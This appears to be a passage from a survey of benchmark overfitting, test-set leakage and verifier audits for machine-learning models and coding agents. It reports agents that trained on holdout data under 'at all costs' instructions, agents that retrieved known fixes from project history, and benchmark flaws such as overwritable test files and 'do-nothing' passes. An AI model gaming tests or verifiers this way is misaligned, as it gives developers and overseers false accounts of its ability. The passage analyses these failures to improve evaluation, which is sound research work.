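Bertran and colleagues studied how much information an agent needs from a holdout set. The agent, a Claude Opus model, edited training code for eight datasets, including census records and data for image recognition, language modelling and training a reward model on human preferences. In one condition, the agent saw each trained model's exact holdout score; in the other, it learned only whether the latest model was the best so far.

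For all eight datasets, the one-bit condition produced models that did as well or slightly better on the hidden data. The useful changes were probably large enough that knowing their exact size added little. In the five classification tasks, accuracy on the reused and hidden data differed by at most 1.9 points in the one-bit condition, within the limits Bertran and colleagues had proved.

They then tested whether successful strategies can be described briefly. Whenever an agent that saw exact scores reached a new best result, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but not the holdout data, the original code or the log. It came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were in image recognition, where the summary left out necessary details.

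The summaries did carry information, because without one the fresh agent only matched the original run's first attempt. In a language modelling example with about 30 non-standard choices, performance held up with a 16-token summary but fell sharply with an eight-token one, which had no room for the batch size and some other settings.

These results support the earlier explanation that ordinary research overfits little because its successful strategies are short. The fresh agent never saw the holdout data, so it could match the score only if most of that score came from the strategy rather than from luck on particular examples.

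If the account is right, overfitted results should also not survive the summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the individual holdout examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For several datasets, they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the holdout set or adding wrong labels. Many agents trained directly on the holdout examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the holdout result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data.

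As predicted, fresh agents with a 128-token summary could not reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce the results at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. The method therefore detected every case of overfitting and gave false alarms at about 9% of the other checkpoints.

Some overfitted strategies can still be described in a few words. "Train on the holdout examples" is very short, but the fresh agent failed because it didn't have the examples. A message that let it rebuild the same model would have to include them.

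This safeguard could fail if the language model saw the holdout examples during its own training. A fresh agent could then use them without receiving them in the summary, and naming the dataset might be enough for the agent to recall them. The one-bit limit has the same weakness, because it controls only what the agent learns during the run.

Comparing the reused and hidden data may not reveal such memorisation either, because for most of the datasets the two are halves of the same public test data. A model that had memorised all of it would do unusually well on both halves, so the gap between its scores would stay small.

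Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. The agents improved gradually over many attempts instead of starting at their best, and very short summaries made the fresh agents worse. They also prohibited pretrained image models in the ImageNet task. The same pattern appeared in the one synthetic dataset of the eight, whose examples are unlikely to have been in any training data. The researchers accept that this evidence isn't conclusive and suggest repeating the experiment with data collected after the model's training ended.

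### Proposers that weren't trying to cheat

None of these experiments tested an agent that set out to exploit promotion decisions. Bertran and colleagues' high-pressure agents had full access to the holdout examples, so they did not need to exploit the decisions. In the one-bit condition, the instructions were neutral and ended with "Let the metric decide." The experiments therefore don't show what a determined agent could do with one bit at a time.

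The proposer described earlier, which turns decisions into a false improvement, is a mathematical construction by Sun and colleagues. The proposer in their Covertype runs was a seven-billion-parameter model that could change at most two settings at a time, so it had little opportunity to carry out such an attack and probably little ability to plan one. REUSE's theorem covers a hostile proposer as long as only the decisions leak out. PACE has no proof for that case, and its low rate of false promotions with cooperative proposers doesn't show how it would perform against a capable agent trying to get its changes accepted.

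## What retested benchmarks and leaderboards show

The experiments in the previous section lasted hours or days, but thousands of developers have worked on the same public benchmarks for years and published their scores. Researchers can check those scores by collecting new tasks, or by comparing them with results on tasks that stayed hidden. Two such checks in 2019 found far less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. Checks of language models in 2025 and 2026 found bigger problems, some of which don't depend on reusing the test set.

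### New images for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 guided research on image recognition for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers had become fitted to the test images in these datasets. The researchers repeated the original steps for gathering and labelling pictures, collecting 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

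They divide the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse has inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true accuracy on the old and new kinds of image. Sampling error is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images, so it can't explain the ImageNet drop.

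Comparing a series of models gives some indication of how large each gap is, which one model's results can't show. Each point of progress on the old images corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models would have had the largest adaptivity gap, and their lead over older models would have shrunk on the new images. It grew instead, which suggests that the new images were harder for every model.

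Harder images can produce ratios above one without any help from the models, because a model close to 100% has few right answers at risk. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple theory in which each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty. If all images become harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Applying this to some of their published accuracies gives:

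| Classifier | Old images | New images | Drop | Fall in Φ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, strongest on old images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the older method and the strongest classifier lost the same amount on this scale, so there is no sign that the strongest classifier had overfitted more. On ImageNet, the strongest classifier lost slightly more than AlexNet. If it had lost only 0.31, it would have scored about 1.5 points higher on the new images. Mild overfitting could explain the larger loss, but so could new images that vary more in difficulty.

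Small choices about which images to include had a large effect on models' accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set based on how often online workers had selected each image as showing a given category. In one version, the average selection rate was 73%, and models scored 11.8 points below their accuracy on the original set. In another, the average was 93%, and they scored 2.1 points above it. All the images were correctly labelled and came from the same pool. The original images had an average selection rate of 71%, so selection rate alone doesn't explain why the 73% version was harder than the original.

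The study also can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Detecting that requires splitting the test set at random and keeping one part secret from the start.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

In Kaggle competitions, participants see their score on a public part of the test set after each submission, while their score on a private part stays hidden until the end. The split is usually random, so a difference between the two scores can't be explained by one part having harder tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

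In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score, the average public score was within two points of the private one, and about as often below it as above. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and almost no gap between the two. For the four largest competitions, the paper looks at the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most overfitted. Their public scores were about one point above their private scores in one competition and about one point below in another.

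A finer test did find more large gaps than chance would produce. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as we would expect from mild overfitting. But the test treats submissions as independent, and many of them resemble each other.

Five Kaggle competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and the others had very little test data, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from seven people. The paper doesn't attribute these gaps to adaptive overfitting, partly because they were smaller among the very best submissions. It still recommends at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it. SWE-bench Verified has 500, so the reassuring results from Kaggle don't necessarily apply to it.

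The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both 2019 studies as evidence that overfitting from reuse was not the main problem. Automated searches have a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalyses runs of searches for good training settings. Overtuning occurs when a search ends with settings that do worse on separate test data than settings it had chosen earlier. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, so the other 40% or so lost some of the progress they had made, as a loop does after a false promotion.

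### Three causes of an inflated score

ImageNet classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images that didn't include the test images. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where many benchmarks are also published. Their scores can be too high for three different reasons:

| Cause | What it requires | Does keeping the tasks secret prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in picking the winner | Several systems of similar ability and a limited number of tasks | No |
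| Adaptation to feedback | Scores or decisions from earlier submissions | No, if developers still receive the feedback |
| Exposed items | Access to questions, answers or hidden tests, in training or during the run | Yes, as long as the secret holds |

### Luck in picking the winner

Suppose ten systems each truly solve 78% of tasks, and any two of them get different results on 10% of tasks. On a test of 500 tasks, the best of the ten would score about 79.5% on average. The 1.5-point excess is the winner's curse again, and it would be just as large on a private test because it requires neither exposed tasks nor feedback.

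Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this excess for SWE-bench Verified. Their snapshot of the leaderboard from February 2026 has 173 entries, each a combination of a model and an agent program. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. The estimate uses a bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by drawing tasks repeatedly from the existing one:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
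2. Score all 173 entries on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Average this difference over 5,000 draws, then multiply it by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample contains more noise.

The correction lowers the leaders' score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. Each draw uses fewer tasks than an ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 and treat small leads in the data as real. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so nearly tied entries change places about as often as equally good ones would. Every draw uses the same tasks for all entries, so the method also accounts for their tendency to solve the same ones.

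Xu and colleagues use the same draws to see how secure the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. For each entry, the researchers calculate a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its draws, then group neighbouring entries whose ranges all share at least one rank. The top group has 13 entries, or 24 if the ranges have to cover 95% of draws.

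The correction was tested by ranking the entries on half of the tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the true scores are known, and the correction reduced the winner's average excess over its true score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The estimate for the real leaderboard varies somewhat with the method. A robustness check gave 1.12 points instead of 0.9, so about one point is a fair summary.

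Benchmarks with fewer tasks need larger corrections. The correction was 3.86 points for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks and 81 models, and 0.09 points for WildBench, which has 988 tasks and 63 models. Halving the expected excess takes about four times as many tasks.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the estimated excess. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that the seven records were false, because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too. A paired test would be needed to judge how strong each lead was.

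The correction assumes that the entries were not fitted to the tasks. The earlier prompt that contains the answers to eight holdout tasks violates this assumption. Those tasks appear in the bootstrap draws as often as any others, and the prompt solves them each time, so the method counts the resulting advantage as ability.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a separate pool of tasks to evaluate prompts that were tuned on benchmark tasks. They freeze a shortlist of tuned prompts and split the pool many times, each time using one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to score the prompts. In experiments with 11 open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

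However, their main setting weights prompts almost equally. A prompt that is ten points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reported number is therefore close to the average for the shortlist, while a developer would normally deploy the best prompt on it.

### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

A leaderboard shows only the results that developers chose to submit. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) report that SWE-bench Verified had 133 entries by September 2025, based on 59 distinct approaches, and that 74 of the entries came from companies. If a developer tried ten versions and submitted only the best, Xu and colleagues' calculation leaves out the other nine, and the true excess could be larger than one point.

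The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between pairs of model answers. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena allowed a small group of companies to test several private variants of a model and publish only their preferred variant's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. One company tested 27 variants before a release. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points.

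The operators reject this account. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that any company may submit as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more. The paper also reports submitting two copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1054. LMArena points out that the margins of error, about 20 to 27 points, overlap. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the paper's simulation draws ratings from a normal distribution instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, so the result depends entirely on the chosen spread. The reply's own simulation with 50 identical variants found an effect about ten times smaller.

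The published margins give a rough idea of who is right about the size. If they are 95% intervals, a rating has a standard error of 10 to 14 points. The best of ten identical variants would then be rated about 16 to 21 points too high, which is far less than 100 but enough to change the order of close competitors.

A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. With a standard error of 12, most of that spread would come from real differences between the variants, and luck would account for only about three of the 100 points. The company would have found a variant that voters prefer, and that variant's rating would be nearly correct. The company would still have an unfair advantage over competitors who couldn't test as many variants.

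This differs from overfitting a fixed set of tasks, because each variant faces new votes. A company learns from private testing what the site's visitors like. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the site's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether it is positive depends on how well a visitor's vote reflects what other users need, which is a question of distribution shift and of the verifier. The site is now called Arena, and the April 2026 version of its testing policy requires companies to confirm that the model they test before release is identical to the one they release. This stops a company from advertising one variant's rating and releasing another, but a company can still test several variants and release the one with the luckiest rating.

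### Test questions in the training data

The clearest evidence of exposed items comes from models that write out test questions that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which are language models that have had only their initial training on text. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, then kept writing after its answer. A test item counted as leaked if the model reproduced a different question from the same benchmark in full, with the reference answer.

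Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In one case it copied a spelling mistake from the original. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval, and the models from DeepSeek and Tencent each reproduced less than 10%. ERNIE also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while the other three models reproduced none of it. Models can therefore differ greatly in their exposure to the same benchmark.

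The paper recalculates each score with every leaked item marked wrong, to show how much leakage could matter. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6 and its rank falls from first to last of the four. The averages of the DeepSeek and Tencent models fall by less than two points.

This calculation assumes the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak, which is too harsh. On GSM8K, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. But the same figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it had reproduced and 86% of the others. If the others were equally difficult and new to the model, the leak added only about five points. They may not have been new, since a model can learn from a problem without being able to recite it. On HumanEval, only six problems were left and the model solved all six, so this score gives almost no information about its programming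 ability.

Whether the incumbent and the candidate share the exposure matters for a promotion decision. If they use the same base model and differ only in their prompts, both will usually solve a memorised task, so the task is a tie and drops out of a paired test. If the candidate switches to a base model that was trained on more of the test, those tasks become wins. Deliberate training on the test set has a similar effect, as in the high-pressure runs by Bertran and colleagues, but switching base models can have this effect even when neither the developer nor the loop does anything wrong.

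Hidden tests can leak as well. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks an agent's work against rules that the task description doesn't always mention. Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules missing from the description in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. In a replication, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks for the new model and 1 of 63 for the old one.

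In one example, the model was asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach and listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. Another language model also decided what counted as a case. The stronger evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict it.

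### Answers that an agent finds during the test

An agent can also find the answer in the task itself while working on it. Some SWE-bench issues already contain the fix because the person who reported the problem suggested one. An agent that copies it will pass the unit tests without working out a solution. Rewording the issue or keeping it out of training data wouldn't help, because the agent would still be given the fix.

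In other cases the agent has to look for the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. An auditing agent read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix from the project's history or the web. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked both routes. For another model, GLM-5.2, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a 21.5-point difference between the ordinary score and the score with such controls.

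The share of undeserved successes may be lower than 63%, because the agent might have solved some of those issues without looking up the fix. The change in score after blocking access is a better measure. It compares the same model on the same tasks, so neither memorised questions nor a difference in difficulty can explain the change. Some of the drop may still come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

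### Old tasks against changed ones

Most retests of language models change the tasks instead. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of programming problems, and updates the tests to match. In the replication by *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, both models lost ground:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
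| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper treats this as a sign that models overfit to familiar benchmarks. But the results resemble those for ImageNet, where every model's score dropped, the ranking stayed the same, and harder images were the likely cause. The two drops do not rule out that the changed tasks are harder than the originals. The 2.5-point difference between the drops is well within the noise for 89 tasks. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE also draws on private code to keep its problems out of training data, which makes memorisation less likely, though not impossible.

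Changing only the wording should affect difficulty less. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had a language model paraphrase the science questions of the ARC benchmark and found that two small models became less accurate. Navarro Carranza notes that the models may have memorised the original wording or may be sensitive to phrasing in general. The paraphrasing may also have made some questions less clear.

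Repairs to a benchmark can shift scores just as much. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 with version 2.1, in which the maintainers fixed faulty tasks. The average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old verifier accepted wrong outputs. Across 24 changed tasks, the average rose from about 39% to 51%, enough to raise the score on the full set of 89 tasks by about three points. Someone comparing an old agent's published score on version 2.0 with a new agent's score on 2.1 could mistake this increase for progress.

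### What published scores cannot separate

Suppose a system scores 80% on an old benchmark and 68% on newly written tasks. Luck, adaptation to the old benchmark, earlier exposure to its items and harder new tasks could each explain part of the 12-point gap, and the two scores don't show how much each contributed. Other evidence can isolate some of these causes, but no single kind isolates them all.

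When a random half of the test set is kept secret, as on Kaggle, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap between scores on the two halves, so the gap reflects luck and adaptation. As with the split datasets in the previous section, this comparison doesn't detect exposure to the test data from before the split, because that exposure inflates scores on both halves. New tasks would reveal it, but they may be harder or easier than the original ones.

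A model whose training ended before anyone published the old tasks could serve as a reference, because it can't have memorised them. If it lost ten points on the new tasks, only about two points of a newer model's 12-point drop would be left to explain. This works only if the same kinds of task are difficult for both models. The same increase in difficulty also lowers a weaker model's score by more points than the score of a model close to 100%, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

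When a model recites a test question, that proves it was exposed to the question, but not that it would have failed without the exposure. The number of private attempts behind a submission is also usually unknown, so a developer who submits one lucky run out of fifty can have the same leaderboard entry as a developer who submits their only run.

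## Audits of verifiers: how often wrong answers pass

The score comparisons above count every passing answer as correct. Auditors check passing answers for errors that the verifier missed. A 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified rejected about one in five passing patches (the code changes an agent submits to fix an issue). Other audits of the same benchmark rejected a much smaller share, mainly because they used weaker checks.

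### Three ways to find a wrong answer that passed

Auditors can run more tests on patches that passed the official ones. A patch that fails another fair test is wrong, and anyone can repeat the check. But a test only finds the errors it triggers, so a patch that passes every extra test may still be wrong. A test can also check for something the task didn't require, such as the exact wording of an error message, so correct patches can fail it.

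Auditors can also compare the answer with a reference solution, which for a SWE-bench issue is the patch that the project's developers adopted. They run both patches on the same inputs and look for differences in behaviour. A difference doesn't prove an error, because the issue may not specify that behaviour. The comparison also misses any error that the two patches share.

Human reviewers can decide such cases, but they are slow and tend to find only the problems they are looking for. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3%. The reviewers were looking for overly strict tests and vague issue descriptions, so weak tests could easily get through.

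### A wrong patch that passed

One of the SWE-bench tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, it also rejected the point (1, 2), because the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returned a value that Python treats as true.

SymPy's developers changed the check to raise an error only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. The agent CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off. The point (1, 2) then worked, and the patch passed the official tests.

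Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the mistake with a test that creates a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, again with evaluation off. The developers' version correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's version creates the invalid point.

### The SWE-bench record

Wang and colleagues examined all 877 passing patches from three agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other test files, except for unstable tests and tests of coding style. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

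They then had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch would give different results. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the disputed behaviour. From this sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

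In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, ran them on the developers' and the agents' patches, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The official test removed values from both variables. When the new test removed values from only one, an agent's patch stopped with an error. The researchers found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for these tasks were wrong.

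They also repaired the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, which could read a comment as the name of a test when a log entry ran over two lines. With the repaired version, they found 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes. In total, allowing for a small overlap, the audit found 169 wrong passes in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting them changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries.

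Two of the same researchers later joined a new team for a more aggressive audit. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 in two stages:

1. It wrote tests for the issue, including tests for code connected to the change that the first new tests had not run.
2. It wrote altered versions of the developers' patch that still passed the official tests. If a faulty version also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. If a correct version failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

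The final tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Patches examined | Additional checks | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from 3 agents | The projects' other test files | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, with hand review | The same 877 | Model-written tests and a reviewed sample | 11.0%, extrapolated |
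| UTBoost | Passing patches of leaderboard entries | GPT-4o's tests and a repaired log reader | 169 patches |
| UTBoost's tests, rerun for SWE-ABS | 11,041, from 30 agents | UTBoost's tests | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | GPT-5's tests | 19.8% |

The last two rows cover the same patches, so the difference between 1.0% and 19.8% must come from the tests. The agents also changed between the 2025 audits and SWE-ABS, which makes 7.8% and 19.8% harder to compare.

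How far scores fall also depends on how much effort goes into writing the tests and which model writes them. In SWE-ABS, GPT-5's first set of tests lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Testing more of the connected code increased the drop to 11.3 points, and the tests against faulty versions increased it to 14.6. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5's tests lowered the average score by 19.4 points and GLM-4.7's by 15.9.

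### Whether the stronger tests reject correct patches

Yu and colleagues inspected the SWE-ABS tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests demanded details specific to the developers' solution, so a correct patch could fail. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with such tests and doesn't show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

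Even after the correction, the 53 tasks account for 501 rejections, almost a quarter of the total. Excluding these tasks gives a more cautious figure of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of those that had passed.

The researchers also classified 100 rejected patches by type of error. Faulty logic accounted for 47 and incomplete fixes for 35. This suggests that most rejections were justified, but the reviewers were classifying errors and did not judge blind whether each patch was right.

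Unclear requirements are harder to resolve. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new method uses an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches, including the top-ranked agent's, don't, so they fail if someone entered the password as a number.

All 25 patches passed because the official test uses only a text password. SWE-ABS counts them as wrong, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Another reviewer might have called these patches undecidable, as Wang and colleagues did with two thirds of their sample.

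On this evidence, at least 10% of passing patches are wrong, and probably about 15% or more of those from the leading agents of late 2025. Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the SWE-ABS method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The drop across the whole benchmark would be somewhat smaller, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

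### Other benchmarks for agents

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied a checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged results. They measured the effect of several flaws, including some in how the tasks were set up:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes when the customer's request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
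| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | The share of correct programs is about 31 points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | Loose text matching, and a model judge that accepts empty replies | Scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
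| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

These effects are not directly comparable. The 31 points for KernelBench come from rechecking programs that an AI system had written. The 38% for τ-bench and the 100% for SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting each benchmark's flaw, so an ordinary agent's score may be much less inflated.

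Such flaws can still lead a development loop to select the wrong changes. On τ-bench, an agent changed to give up more easily would pass more of the impossible requests, even if it were no better at working out what the airline's rules allow. The agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that does nothing.

For *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers on solutions they had altered. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they cut parts out of the reference solution or damaged its output, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions across 33 tasks. Of these 44, the researchers found that 34 still met every requirement and ten, from six tasks, were wrong.

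Zhang and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench's official verifiers err mainly by accepting wrong solutions. However, they checked by hand only the altered versions that the tests had accepted, so they would have missed any correct version that the tests rejected. They also excluded 22 tasks whose tests rejected the reference solution, attributing these failures to their own computing environment. The experiment therefore shows that false accepts occur, but not that they outnumber false rejects.

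Their results for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, are stronger evidence, because they tested both correct and incorrect variants of the reference solution. None of the 146 verifiers rejected a correct variant. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and on average these verifiers caught only 53% of such mistakes. On another 23 tasks, doing nothing earned the full score.

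Verifiers written by language models, by contrast, rejected many correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, those generated by the Veritas system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A developer who replaced the official tests with them would probably get fewer false accepts but many more false rejects.

### Error rates of model judges

MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses a language model to check each answer against a list of facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this judge on all 500 tasks. When they submitted the reference facts word for word, it marked every fact as present on only 475 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. Its false rejects are therefore at least as serious a problem as its false accepts.

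It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice, even at temperature zero. If it were equally unstable on agents' answers, two identical systems would get different marks on about 14% of tasks. The difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5 tasks (1.7 percentage points).

### What happens when a system keeps trying

Stroebl and colleagues measured in 2024 how false accepts increase with repeated attempts. They used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the larger set of tests in HumanEval+ to determine which solutions were correct. A model could keep trying, up to a set number of attempts, until one of its solutions passed the verifier.

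The proportion of false accepts rose with the number of attempts. Each new attempt at a problem is as likely to be right as the last, but models solve the easy problems within a few tries. The remaining problems are harder, so a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. Assuming a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main analysis, even ignoring the compute the attempts use.

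Those models are now old, and HumanEval's problems are short, but the earlier figures from Rao and colleagues show the same rise on mathematics problems with a more recent model, Qwen3-8B. Their verifier compared only the final result with the answer key. Three mathematicians with doctorates re-marked 100 passing answers from each of three groups (two attempts, three or four, and five to eight), without knowing which group an answer came from. They found that 28%, 35% and 49% of the answers were wrong, respectively. The increase from 28% to 49% is about three times its standard error, but the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance.

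These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. The groups exclude problems on which the model's first two answers both passed, and those problems are likely to be the easiest. The mathematicians also seem to have marked an answer wrong if its reasoning was unsound, even when the final result was correct. Someone who needs only the result would not count such an answer as a false accept.

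The number of attempts also affects promotion tests. A candidate allowed eight retries against the verifier will get more false accepts than an incumbent allowed two.

### Whether error rates differ between systems

False accepts do not change a ranking if they affect all systems equally. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' passing solutions are wrong, but equal false-accept rates would also produce this pattern, because weaker models submit more wrong solutions.

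SWE-ABS allows a more direct comparison. If its tests are correct, an agent's false-accept rate is the number of patches they reject divided by the number of tasks the agent did not truly solve. For the five highest-ranked agents, this gives:

| Agent | Official tests | Stronger tests | Rank | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th | 44% |
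| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st | 35% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th | 40% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd | 36% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th | 38% |

The false-accept rate for all 30 agents together is 36%. If TRAE and live-SWE-agent had both had that rate, TRAE's measured lead of 1.4 points would have meant a true lead of 2.2 points. With the stronger tests, TRAE is 3.2 points behind. Its high false-accept rate is partly a selection effect, since an agent that comes first under weak tests is likely to have benefited from them more than most.

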